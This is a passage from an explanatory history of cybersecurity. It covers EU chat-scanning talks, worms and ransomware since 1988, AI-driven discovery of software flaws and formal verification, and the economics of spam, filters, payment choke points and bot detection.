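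Negotiators are now working on permanent rules. The main dispute is whether companies may choose to scan all their users or must scan particular suspects (Meister, 2026, *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*). At least nine governments want voluntary scanning to cover known images, new images and grooming. The European Parliament wants searches for known material only, aimed at specific people and approved by a judge. That would be closer to an ordinary police search, though it would miss abusers whom nobody yet suspects.

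In June the negotiators provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out. But the Irish government, which chairs the Council of member states, has since proposed that the voluntary rules no longer expressly protect them. German lawyers warn that this could permit scanning on phones before encryption, according to Reuter (2026) in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. On 1 December, nearly 600 security and privacy researchers signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to Breyer (2026), a former member of the Parliament who campaigns against the regulation, in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. The next round of talks is due on 8 December 2026. If the talks fail, the interim law stays in force and encrypted messages remain exempt until April 2028.

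## Malware, 1988 to today

Encrypting a message does little good if someone has broken into the computer that displays it. Intruders often get in through a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software that lets people do things its maker never intended. The maker can fix the flaw with a *patch*, which users then have to install. Malware, short for malicious software, includes *viruses*, which attach themselves to files or programs and spread when someone opens them, and *worms*, which spread from computer to computer without anyone's help. *Ransomware* scrambles a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key.

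Malware costs almost nothing to copy, and people write it with the same tools they use for legitimate software. Many countries punish people for spreading it, but none has had much hope of keeping it from those who want it. Societies have therefore responded mostly by adapting, from the start.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the early internet. It deleted nothing, but a design mistake made it infect the same machines repeatedly until they became too slow to use. Purdue cyberTAP's *Do you know what the Morris worm is?* (2024) reports that it hit around 6,000 of the 60,000 connected computers within 24 hours. Morris's friend Paul Graham later recalled that someone had produced the 6,000 figure by guessing the size of the network and then guessing that the worm had reached a tenth of it.

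University programmers soon worked out how to stop the worm, but they struggled to tell each other, because many sites had disconnected from the network that carried their email. William Scherlis of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, proposed a "National Computer Infection Action Team". Twelve days after the outbreak, DARPA agreed with Carnegie Mellon University to set up such a team in Pittsburgh, according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015). The team became known as CERT, the Computer Emergency Response Team. People who found a flaw could now report it to CERT, which could warn everyone else. Hundreds of similar teams exist today.

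### Ten minutes in January 2003

A team like CERT can help if an outbreak lasts long enough for people to act. In July 2001 the Code Red worm infected 359,000 computers in a day, and the number of infected machines doubled about every 37 minutes. On 25 January 2003 infections by another worm, Slammer, doubled every 8.5 seconds. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) calculated this rate from traffic that reached unused parts of the internet.

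Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines. Starting from one machine, that takes about 16.2 doublings, because 2^16.2 is roughly 75,000:

16.2 × 8.5 seconds ≈ 138 seconds

At that pace, the worm would have infected about 130 machines worldwide after one minute, too few for almost anyone to notice, and about 18,000 after two minutes. Code Red needed 18.5 doublings to reach 359,000 machines, which takes more than 11 hours at 37 minutes per doubling.

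Slammer took about ten minutes to infect 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines, and it would have been faster if it had not clogged the networks it was using to spread. Many networks began to block the worm's traffic within an hour, which was too late. Blocking relieved the congestion, but Moore and colleagues found that it did nothing to limit the number of infections. It was unusually easy to block Slammer, because little legitimate traffic used the same channel. If the worm had spread through ordinary web traffic, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm itself.

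Protecting machines beforehand would have worked much better, and Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier. A worm that tries addresses at random finds vulnerable machines at a rate proportional to their number, so if nine in ten owners had installed the patch, the doubling time would have been about 85 seconds instead of 8.5. The worm would still have finished spreading in roughly 20 minutes, but it would have infected at most 7,500 machines.

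Slammer carried no destructive instructions. It still led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures, simply by overloading networks and database servers.

### Why mass worms became rarer

In January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff that security should come before new features. The company stopped most work on Windows for about two months while thousands of programmers looked for flaws. In October 2003 it began releasing patches on a fixed day each month, so that companies could plan when to test and install them.

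The biggest change for ordinary users came in August 2004, with a free update to Windows XP. It turned on the firewall, which blocks incoming connections that the computer did not request. Windows XP had included a firewall since 2001, but it was off by default and few people knew about it. The update also pressed users to accept automatic patches. It added memory protections that stop the computer from running instructions stored in areas meant only for data, so an attack could fail even if the software still had a flaw.

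These measures were defences, and they had an advantage over seat belts in that people were protected unless they turned them off. The major worms show why that mattered. In every case below, a patch was available before the outbreak:

| Worm | Time between patch and outbreak | Machines infected |
|---|---|---|
| Code Red, 2001 | 1 month | 359,000 |
| Slammer, 2003 | 6 months | At least 75,000 |
| Blaster, 2003 | 26 days | Hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions |
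| Sasser, 2004 | 17 days | Hundreds of thousands or more |
| Conficker, 2008 | 1 month | Millions |
| WannaCry, 2017 | 2 months | More than 200,000 |

Large Windows worms came every year from 2001 to 2004 and only occasionally afterwards. The timing is consistent with Microsoft's changes having worked, but other things changed too. Many households bought home routers, which also block unrequested connections. Malware writers increasingly wanted money rather than attention, and disrupting the internet for a day earned them nothing. Many preferred to take over computers quietly and use them to send spam.

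The best evidence that secure defaults helped is that worms stayed common where defaults were poor. In August 2005 the Zotob worm mainly hit Windows 2000, an older system without the new defaults, while updated XP machines largely escaped. In 2016 the Mirai worm infected as many as 600,000 cameras, routers and similar devices, many of which still had their factory passwords. Secure defaults probably caused much of the decline in worms, though nobody has measured how much, and they did not end the problem, since Conficker still spread.

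### How extortion became a business

In December 1989 a biologist named Joseph Popp posted about 20,000 floppy disks labelled as information about AIDS. A program on the disks hid the files on victims' computers and displayed a demand for $189, payable to a post office box in Panama. Police soon caught Popp, and extortionists did not have a safe way to collect ransoms until much later.

Cryptocurrency let victims pay ransoms to strangers abroad without a bank that might block or reverse the transfer. The CryptoLocker gang began taking payment in bitcoin in 2013, and many other gangs copied it.

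Criminals then divided up the work. The developers of a ransomware program rent it to "affiliates", who carry out the attacks and usually keep most of the ransom. Other criminals, called access brokers, specialise in breaking into companies and selling the access. *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026), by the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis, estimates that these brokers received at least $14 million in 2025. The average price of access fell from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, partly because automation and stolen passwords had created a glut. An affiliate therefore doesn't need programming skill or much money.

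The costs to victims have been far larger than the ransoms:

| Attack | What happened | Ransom paid | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, May 2017 | A worm locked computers in about 150 countries | About $140,000 in total | £92 million for England's health service, and billions of dollars worldwide |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Russian military hackers spread a worm through Ukrainian tax software | Almost nothing | About $10 billion |
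| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | The main fuel pipeline to the US East Coast closed for five days | $4.4 million, about half of it later recovered | No reliable total; fuel shortages in several states |
| Change Healthcare, February 2024 | Insurance claims and prescriptions stalled across the United States | $22 million | About $3.1 billion for its parent company in 2024 |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Car production stopped in several countries | Not disclosed | £1.9 billion |

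NotPetya looked like ransomware, but it had no working way to restore the files. The shipping company Maersk lost almost all the servers that controlled access to its network. Maersk recovered partly because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected one of these servers before NotPetya arrived, leaving its data intact.

Luck also limited WannaCry. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, registered a web address he found in its code, which turned out to stop the worm from spreading. The attackers who broke into Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare used logins that required only a password, so they didn't need a software flaw.

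Some of the harm is physical. Economists at the University of Minnesota compared patients who were already in hospital when ransomware struck to similar patients at other times and places. They estimated that attacks killed 42 to 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for elderly and disabled Americans, between 2016 and 2021.

### Making extortion pay less

Backups are the most direct remedy for ransomware, because a victim that can restore its files does not need to buy the key. Colonial Pipeline paid, but the decryption tool it received was so slow that the company relied on its own backups anyway. Gangs responded to backups by looking for them and destroying them. In late 2019 they also began to steal data and threaten to publish it, which backups cannot prevent.

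Paying extortionists may not help victims much either. When police took down the LockBit gang in February 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). Coveware, which negotiates with extortionists for victims, says many professional advisers had recommended payment because they thought LockBit would keep its promises to protect its reputation.

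Insurance spreads the cost of an attack and can also improve security. After heavy losses in 2020 and 2021, many insurers refused customers who lacked offline backups or a second step at login. Critics fear that insurance encourages victims to pay ransoms, but the British think tank RUSI found no compelling evidence in 2023 that insured victims were much more likely to pay. One worm can also hit thousands of customers at once, which is a worse problem. Insurers tried to avoid paying the drug company Merck's $1.4 billion claim for NotPetya by calling the attack an act of war. A New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in May 2023. By then Lloyd's of London had begun requiring its insurers to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks.

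Sanctions make it illegal to pay particular criminals. The United States imposed them on the Russian gang Evil Corp in 2019, and the gang began using other names so that victims would not know whom they were paying. In 2025 governments increasingly targeted the companies that rent servers to criminals. Each company serves many gangs, so targeting one can disrupt several gangs at once, but other firms can replace it.

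Police operations have had mixed results too. The FBI spent seven months inside the network of the Hive gang, and by January 2023 it had given victims decryption keys that saved them an estimated $130 million in ransoms. In December 2023 it disrupted another gang, ALPHV, which retaliated by telling its affiliates they could now attack hospitals. Two months later, an affiliate attacked Change Healthcare. The affiliate complained that ALPHV's leaders had kept the whole $22 million ransom, and a second gang then demanded money for the same stolen data.

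Chainalysis reports that some analysts now count as many as 85 active extortion groups, many of them small. Takedowns have not reduced the number of attacks, but they have probably made the business less profitable, since criminals trust each other less and some newer malware is poorly made.

Governments could also ban victims from paying ransoms. A company about to collapse may gain by paying, but each payment encourages the gang to attack others. North Carolina banned its public bodies from paying in 2021, and Florida followed in 2022. In July 2025 the British government said it would ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. Public bodies often pay. In a survey by the security company Sophos (2026), 72 per cent of the state and local governments paid, a higher share than in any other sector.

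The case against a ban on ransom payments is strongest for hospitals, which may have to choose between breaking the law and leaving patients without care. Companies might also pay in secret, which would make it harder for police to trace the payments. Nobody has shown that attacks fell in North Carolina or Florida after their bans, and gangs that attack thousands of organisations worldwide may not notice one state's law.

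### Whether fewer victims pay

Chainalysis's figures suggest that refusing to pay has become normal. The shares for 2022 to 2024 come from Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*:

| Year | First estimate of payments | Later estimate | Share of victims paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $457 million | $567 million | 78.9% |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | $1.25 billion | 72.2% |
| 2024 | $813 million | $892 million | 63.8% |
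| 2025 | $820 million | May exceed $900 million | 28% |

The totals cover only payments Chainalysis has identified, so they nearly always rise later. The apparent 8 per cent fall in 2025 could disappear in the next revision. The totals also leave out most of the harm. MGM Resorts refused to pay a ransom in 2023 but estimated its losses at more than $100 million, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*.

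The share of victims who pay is even less reliable, because the number of victims comes largely from the gangs' own websites. Attacks claimed there rose 50 per cent in 2025, but some gangs repost old victims or copy them from other gangs. False claims probably account for some of the fall in the share paying, from 64 to 28 per cent in one year, which is hard to explain by better backups alone.

In the Sophos survey, by contrast, 48 per cent of victims paid when criminals had encrypted their data, close to the average of the past four years. The two sources may conflict less than they seem to, because only 56 per cent of the attacks that Sophos counted led to encryption, so those payers made up about 27 per cent of all victims (0.56 × 0.48). But the survey shows no sign that victims with encrypted files have become less willing to pay. It covers 2,158 security and technology managers in 17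 countries, who may not all admit to a payment, and Sophos sells protection against ransomware.

About 85 per cent of Coveware's clients paid ransoms in early 2019. SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025* puts the share at 23 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. The share reached a new low in the second quarter of 2026, when only 15 per cent paid if criminals had stolen data without encrypting it. Clients who hire a negotiator are not typical victims, but the series has covered roughly the same kind of client throughout. Together, the sources support a real decline in paying, smaller than the one in Chainalysis's table and probably greatest for stolen data.

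Criminals have adapted to that as well. In the same quarter, Coveware saw an average payment of $1.88 million but a median of $150,000, because a few victims with very sensitive data paid a great deal. One gang, Silent Ransom, concentrated on law firms. Its members phoned employees, posing as technical support, and some walked into offices and persuaded staff to let them use the computers.

### AI finds the flaws

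Finding a serious flaw used to take an expert days or months. In February 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* that a model from the AI company Anthropic had found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. In April, Anthropic gave a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, but withheld it from the public.

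Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older AI model.

Open-source projects, many of which rely on volunteers, could not keep up. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to them, and they had patched 75. Across all levels of severity, they had patched 97 of 1,596 (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The share was low partly because many reports were only weeks old, but companies using another Anthropic model on their own code patched 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

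Bruce Schneier, a security expert, wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that he found the data fishy and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Nearly five months into the project, Garrity (2026) checked the company's public list in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. By then Anthropic had 26,153 findings and had reported fewer than a tenth of them to maintainers. The list showed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. Of the flaws that both the model and maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5 per cent as serious and maintainers rated 51.3 per cent as serious.

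Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that about 91 per cent of findings are real, because the list contains more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. This objection is weaker, because maintainers can reject a bad report in minutes while a fix takes weeks, so rejections will accumulate first. Withdrawn and duplicate entries make up 9 per cent of the list, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure so far, though most findings have not yet been judged. The severity ratings look inflated, but that does not change the large number of real flaws.

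Attackers use AI too. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first zero-day attack tool that Google believes a criminal developed with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch is public. The criminal planned to use the tool widely, but Google thinks it may have found the flaw in time to prevent that. *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that flaws AI discovers are more likely than others to let an intruder run programs on a remote machine.

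So far the evidence slightly favours defenders. They got the strongest AI models first and have fixed thousands of flaws, and few known attacks have depended on AI-made tools. Coveware saw fewer break-ins through software flaws in the second quarter of 2026, as criminals relied more on stolen logins and deception. But victims may not know that an attacker used AI, and these data mostly predate the tools that appeared in the autumn. Openly downloadable models are also only months behind the strongest models in hacking ability. The advantage is mainly limited to organisations that can fix their own code and distribute the fixes quickly.

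### Why slow patching matters

A patch protects the people who install it, but it also reveals the flaw it fixes. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program and work out how to break into computers that still run the old one. This used to take enough skill and time that many companies could delay installing patches with little risk.

Suppose a hospital takes 30 days to install a patch because it has to test the patch on its medical equipment first. If criminals need 25 days to turn the patch into an attack, the hospital is exposed for five days. If AI cuts their time to one day, the hospital is exposed for 29 days, almost six times as long, even though it installs the patch just as quickly as before.

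Two reports from November 2026 suggest that this is already happening. Google discovered an AI tool designed to turn published patches into attacks (Laurente-Ticong, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, 2026). In a test, OpenAI used AI to produce 948 working attacks on known flaws in the Linux operating system in 30 hours. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) puts the cost at $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per attack. These attacks work only for someone who already has limited access to the machine, but such access is cheap to buy.

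Faster patching has its own dangers. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of publicly disclosed flaws passed 100,000 on 13 November 2026, more than twice the total for 2025. That month Microsoft, Apple, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the American aviation regulator all had outages that press reports linked to rushed patches. This count is a poor measure of danger, since it rises when defenders look harder, but someone still has to fix every flaw that matters and install the patch.

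Francis deSouza of Google Cloud expects that AI will eventually make code harder to attack than ever, after a risky transition (deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*). This is plausible for new software, because developers can find flaws before they release it. Old software in factories, clinics and home devices may never get a patch, so its owners could remain at risk as long as they keep the equipment.

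### Proofs instead of patches

Developers usually test a program by running it on many inputs, which can reveal flaws but cannot rule them out. *Formal verification* uses mathematics to prove that a program behaves as specified for every input the proof covers. It used to be too expensive for almost all software. The core of one small operating system, seL4, took about 20 person-years to verify.

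In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years. The work started from existing test programs, which feed data into a library to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that, for 239 of these programs, Claude proved that no input below 64 megabytes could cause a crash or a memory error.

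AI is well suited to writing these proofs because nobody has to trust its reasoning. A small, separate program checks every step and rejects any invalid proof, so the AI can try again. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann had argued in *Prediction* (2025) that AI would make proofs cheap enough for ordinary software.

But a proof covers only what people chose to specify. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) say in *The proof is in the spec* that the hard part is now describing what a program should do and what it runs on. Anthropic and Theorem's proofs assume a simplified model of one type of processor and of Linux. A library that never crashes can still send a password to the wrong person. The proofs could eventually remove many of the memory errors that worms such as Slammer relied on, which patching has not done. But they would not have stopped the intruders at Change Healthcare, who logged in.

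### What the defence costs

Hospitals, schools and businesses have to keep paying for security because attackers keep changing their methods, and most will never know which attacks the spending prevented. Bank of America alone brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. The research company Gartner forecast in 2025 that organisations worldwide would spend about $240 billion on security in 2026. That is nearly 300 times the known ransom payments of 2025, but ransoms are a small part of the harm and would be higher without the spending, so the comparison doesn't show that the money is wasted.

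Few organisations can do that. In Sophos's survey, 34 per cent of organisations with 100 to 250 employees stopped an attack before encryption or extortion, compared with 46 per cent of those with 3,001 to 5,000. The average recovery cost $1.7 million, which could ruin a small company. Volunteers who maintain open-source software also share the burden, because they have to answer thousands of reports about code they give away.

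Automatic updates have also made much of the world dependent on a few companies. These updates are the fastest way to protect people who don't think about security, but an error or an intruder at one supplier can harm all its customers at once. In 2020 Russian spies hid malware in an update from the software company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed it. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying operations in hospitals.

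## Spam, bots and automated abuse, 1994 to today

In April 1994 two immigration lawyers in Arizona, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, posted an advertisement for their services to more than 5,000 online discussion groups. Readers were furious, but the couple said the advertisement had brought in more than $100,000 of business. Others soon did the same by email. Email was meant to let anyone write to anyone, so no authority could decide who was allowed to send messages in bulk.

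A single spam message usually does very little harm. The damage comes from the volume, which is high because sending costs so little.

### Why tiny response rates pay

A catalogue company might pay between $250 and $1,000 to produce and post a thousand advertisements, so it cannot afford to write to people who will almost certainly ignore it. In 2008 a spammer could hire someone to send a million emails for less than $80. These figures come from *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008), a study that measured how many people respond to spam.

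They did this by joining a spam operation. Storm was a large network of infected computers, some of which passed orders to the others. The researchers infected eight machines of their own, waited for Storm to use them as relays, and rewrote the orders on the way through. Links in the spam then led to the researchers' copy of the spammers' online pharmacy, which took no payment details. Over 26 days they recorded the following:

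| Stage | Number | Share of addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Messages that mail servers accepted | about 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the pharmacy | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 0.000008% |

The 28 orders came to $2,731.88, or about $98 each. Spammers who advertised other people's shops typically kept 40 to 50 per cent, so at half, each sale would earn the spammer about $49. How many sales the spammer needs then depends on the cost of sending:

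| Cost of sending a million messages | Spammer breaks even at one sale per |
|---|---|
| $80 | 610,000 addresses |
| $4 | 12 million addresses |
| $1 | 49 million addresses |

The campaign made one sale per 12.4 million addresses. Anyone paying the market price to send the spam would have lost a lot of money, so Kanich and colleagues suspect that Storm's operators were sending it for themselves at a much lower cost. They estimate that the whole pharmacy campaign would bring in about $3.5 million a year, but this figure is rough because it extrapolates from 28 sales in one campaign.

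Filters change this calculation. If sending costs $1 per million, the spammer earns $3.93 per million addresses and keeps $2.93. If better filters stop three quarters of the messages that used to get through, income falls to 98 cents and the campaign loses money. A filter that catches 99 per cent of spam lets through a quarter as much as one that catches 96 per cent, though users may hardly notice the difference.

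### Blocklists and word counts

The first widely used defence was the blocklist, a shared list of internet addresses that have sent spam. Mail servers can refuse anything from those addresses. Spammers responded by sending through other people's infected computers, which gave them a constant supply of new addresses. Blocklists also became faster at adding addresses. Of the computers in the Storm botnet that reported on their deliveries, 81 per cent appeared on one large blocklist, most of them before the researchers saw them receive any instructions. But many mail servers did not use such a list.

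Other filters checked the text of messages. The programmer Paul Graham first wrote rules by hand, and found that the word "click" alone caught 79.7 per cent of his spam. Catching the last few per cent was much harder, and stricter rules blocked more genuine mail. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) described a statistical method that learned the rules from examples. Other researchers had published similar filters in 1998, as Graham acknowledged in *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003), but the 2002 essay made the idea popular.

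Graham started with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 good ones. Suppose "promotion" appears 200 times in the spam and 10 times in the good mail. He doubled the count for good mail, to make the filter less likely to block something genuine, and calculated the probability that a message containing the word is spam:

(200 ÷ 4,000) ÷ (200 ÷ 4,000 + 20 ÷ 4,000) ≈ 0.91

For a new message, the filter takes the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them. Take the short message "Sorry to trouble you, madam. A valuable investment." In Graham's own mail "sorry" had a probability of 0.08, "madam" 0.99, "valuable" 0.82 and "investment" 0.86. If the other words are neutral, the calculation has three steps:

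1. Multiply the probabilities: 0.08 × 0.99 × 0.82 × 0.86 ≈ 0.0559
2. Multiply the probabilities that each word is innocent: 0.92 × 0.01 × 0.18 × 0.14 ≈ 0.00023
3. Divide the first result by the sum of both: 0.0559 ÷ (0.0559 + 0.00023) ≈ 0.996

Graham treated anything above 0.9 as spam, so the filter would catch this message. But a spammer could add words that rarely appear in spam, such as "describe" and "example", which had spam probabilities of 0.01 and about 0.034 in Graham's mail. Adding both lowers the result to about 0.08, and the message gets through.

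Graham proposed that each user train a separate filter. He was a programmer, so his filter could treat the name of the programming language Lisp as strong evidence that a message was genuine. A spammer writing to millions of people could not know which words would have this effect for each of them. On Graham's own mail, the filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no genuine ones, but the test covered only one person, whose correspondence was unusual.

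Spammers misspelled words, padded their messages with passages from novels and put the sales pitch in pictures. They also sent more spam. Graham had hoped that good filters would make spam too unprofitable to send, but by 2008 the world's spammers were sending an estimated 120 billion messages a day. Conversable Economist's *Email Spam Declines?* (2013) put spam at 80 to 90 per cent of all email in the preceding years. Most people saw little of it. According to Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012), email providers discarded the overwhelming majority before it reached even the junk folder.

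### Proving who sent a message

Email originally let senders write any return address they liked, so a criminal could easily pose as a bank. Three standards, introduced between the early 2000s and 2012, make this harder:

| Standard | What it does |
|---|---|
| SPF | The owner of a domain, such as a bank's web address, publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. |
| DKIM | The sending server signs each message with a private key, and the recipient's server checks it with the public one. |
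| DMARC | The owner tells other servers what to do with a message if neither check matches the address the reader sees. |

Spammers can pass all three checks by registering their own domain, perhaps one that looks like the bank's, or by breaking into a genuine account. Authentication therefore identifies the sender but does not show that the sender is honest. It still helps, because a provider can block a domain with a bad record without also blocking the company it imitates.

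Many senders did not authenticate their email until the large providers forced them to. In February 2024 Google began to require three authentication standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, from anyone who sends more than about 5,000 messages a day to Gmail users. These senders must also offer one-click unsubscribing and keep spam complaints below 0.3 per cent. Yahoo introduced similar rules at the same time, and Microsoft followed in 2025. Google reported that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65 per cent. This shows that senders complied, but some of the newly authenticated messages are still spam.

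Legislation achieved less. The American CAN-SPAM Act of December 2003 allowed companies to send unsolicited advertising as long as they did not disguise its origin, gave a postal address and let people opt out. It also overrode stricter state laws, including one in California that would have required consent first. Respectable companies mostly obeyed the act, which is why their unsubscribe links usually work, but criminals abroad ignored it. Graham had suggested that such laws could help a little, because the wording they require makes legal spam easier to filter.

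### McColo

On 11 November 2008 two internet carriers cut off McColo, a hosting company in California, after the journalist Brian Krebs showed them what its customers were doing. McColo hosted the machines that controlled six major networks of infected computers, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (2009). Estimates of the immediate fall in spam worldwide range from 50 to 75 per cent (Hines, *So Long McColo Lows, Oh Well*, 2009).

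Clayton's *How much did shutting down McColo help?* examined email arriving at a British internet provider and confirmed the drop in spam. But email readers benefited less than the drop suggested, because some simple filters had easily caught much of the kind of spam that disappeared. Those filters caught a smaller share of what remained.

The drop in spam was also temporary, because McColo was a choke point only until the gangs found other hosts. The blocklist operator Spamhaus expected the gangs to infect many more computers to replace those they had lost, and *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found that spam had returned to its previous volume. If spam fell by 60 per cent and recovered steadily over four months, the shutdown prevented a little over one month's worth (4 × 0.6 ÷ 2). The pattern resembles the American methamphetamine shortage of 1995.

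### Following the money

Spammers who sell goods also have to get paid. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues examined every stage of the business to find the one that would be hardest to replace. They collected almost a billion spam links over three months, identified the shops behind them and placed more than 100 orders for medicines, software and imitation luxury goods.

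One email advertised Viagra. Its link led to a domain registered through a Russian company. A server in China directed that domain to a website in Brazil. The payment page was in Turkey and the seller's bank was in Azerbaijan. The pills came from Chennai, India, and arrived ten days later.

The authorities could in principle have intervened at any of these stages, but they differed in how many suppliers there were and how easily a seller could switch:

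| Stage | Concentration | Cost of a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Domain names | One registrar had almost 40% of the advertised domains | Often under $1 each in bulk |
| Web hosting | One provider had just over 10% of the web servers | As little as $30 a month |
| Card payments | Three banks handled more than 95% of the advertised goods | Setup fees and days or weeks of delay |

Thousands of banks could process card payments, but few would knowingly take such risky customers. Those that did often held back part of the sellers' revenue in case buyers demanded refunds. The researchers kept buying for another four months, during which many sellers changed banks but only one new bank appeared. Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse certain payments to blacklisted banks. With a few test purchases, investigators could update the blacklist faster than sellers could open new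 accounts.

The result covers only spam that sells products paid for by card, because a criminal who wants a victim's password does not need a bank to process card payments.

### When the card networks acted

Visa tightened its rules in June 2011. It classified online pharmacies as high-risk and raised the fines for banks that served illegal sellers. Around the same time, brand owners began making test purchases and reporting the sellers' accounts to the card networks. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 sales programmes over two years and checked what happened to their next order after an account went out of use:

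| Next order | No complaint (185 accounts) | After a complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Did not go through | 18% | 21% |

Complaints forced sellers to change banks, which could cost them more than $1 million in withheld revenue. But orders failed almost as often when nobody had complained. The comparison is imperfect because some of the accounts that drew no complaints probably closed under other kinds of pressure.

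Sellers of counterfeit software suffered most. Investigators targeted every programme and reported each new account as soon as it appeared, so banks had little reason to accept the sellers as customers. Six of the 16 software accounts with complaints had no successful order afterwards. One participant in a Russian forum wrote that "the sun is setting" on the business, and reported a week later that all the programmes had closed.

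Pharmacies were more numerous and more profitable, and they found ways around the rules. They disguised their transactions, and in the study's last two months nearly 70 per cent of pharmacy payments carried the wrong category code. Some replaced brand-name drugs with generic versions so that the brand owners could not complain. Others demanded identity documents to keep out investigators, but this also turned away customers. One advertiser said that only about 10 per cent of orders were now going through.

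A few sellers who advertised through spam tried accepting Bitcoin, without success. Ransomware gangs later succeeded with it, probably because a company that has lost its files will learn an unfamiliar payment system, while someone shopping for cheap pills will buy them elsewhere.

The pressure did not last everywhere. By 2016, specialist firms were selling card processing designed to survive complaints (McCoy, *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, 2016). BuzzFeed News' *Two-Card Monte* found that Visa and Mastercard rarely shut down merchants accused of fraud. I think the payment studies are the best evidence in this history that a choke point can work, but it worked best when someone kept paying for investigations and the card networks cooperated.

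### Telling people from programs

Spammers also use bots, programs that open accounts, post messages or buy tickets automatically. From about 2000, websites tried to stop the bots with CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for computers. The usual puzzle was a line of distorted letters.

Criminals first got past CAPTCHAs by paying people in poor countries to solve them, for about $1 per thousand by 2010. In 2014 Google reported that its own software could read its hardest distorted text with 99.8 per cent accuracy. Websites switched to asking users to pick out traffic lights or buses, but in 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich solved all of Google's picture puzzles automatically. A 2023 study led by the University of California, Irvine found that bots were generally faster and more accurate than people. Because the puzzles now mainly delay humans, many sites instead monitor how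 visitors behave and what device they use.

Criminals can also buy accounts that someone else has created. Researchers once bought 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers for about $5,000, or four cents each. They used the accounts to train software that recognised others made by the same sellers, and Twitter suspended millions. Immediately afterwards, 90 per cent of the new accounts the researchers bought were already suspended on arrival, but two weeks later the figure had fallen to 50 per cent.

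Even so, making fake accounts more expensive can reduce several kinds of abuse at once. Thomas, Huang and colleagues describe in *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* how online criminals increasingly buy components such as fake accounts from specialists rather than make their own. Requiring a phone number is one way to raise the price, but its effect varies by country. Researchers at Cambridge University reported in 2025 that getting a fake account past a phone check cost about $5 with a Japanese number and about 10 cents with a British one.

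Stronger checks require a passport or a scan of the face or eye. World, a company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, scans people's irises so that each person can prove they are human and register only once. This would make it expensive to create a million fake identities, but it would not stop someone from selling or lending a verified account. Websites also have less reason to exclude every bot now that people use AI agents to shop and make bookings.

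### AI-written messages and music

Graham's filter relied on spam sounding different from a person's normal mail. Language models weaken that assumption because they can write each recipient a different, fluent message that mentions their job or colleagues.

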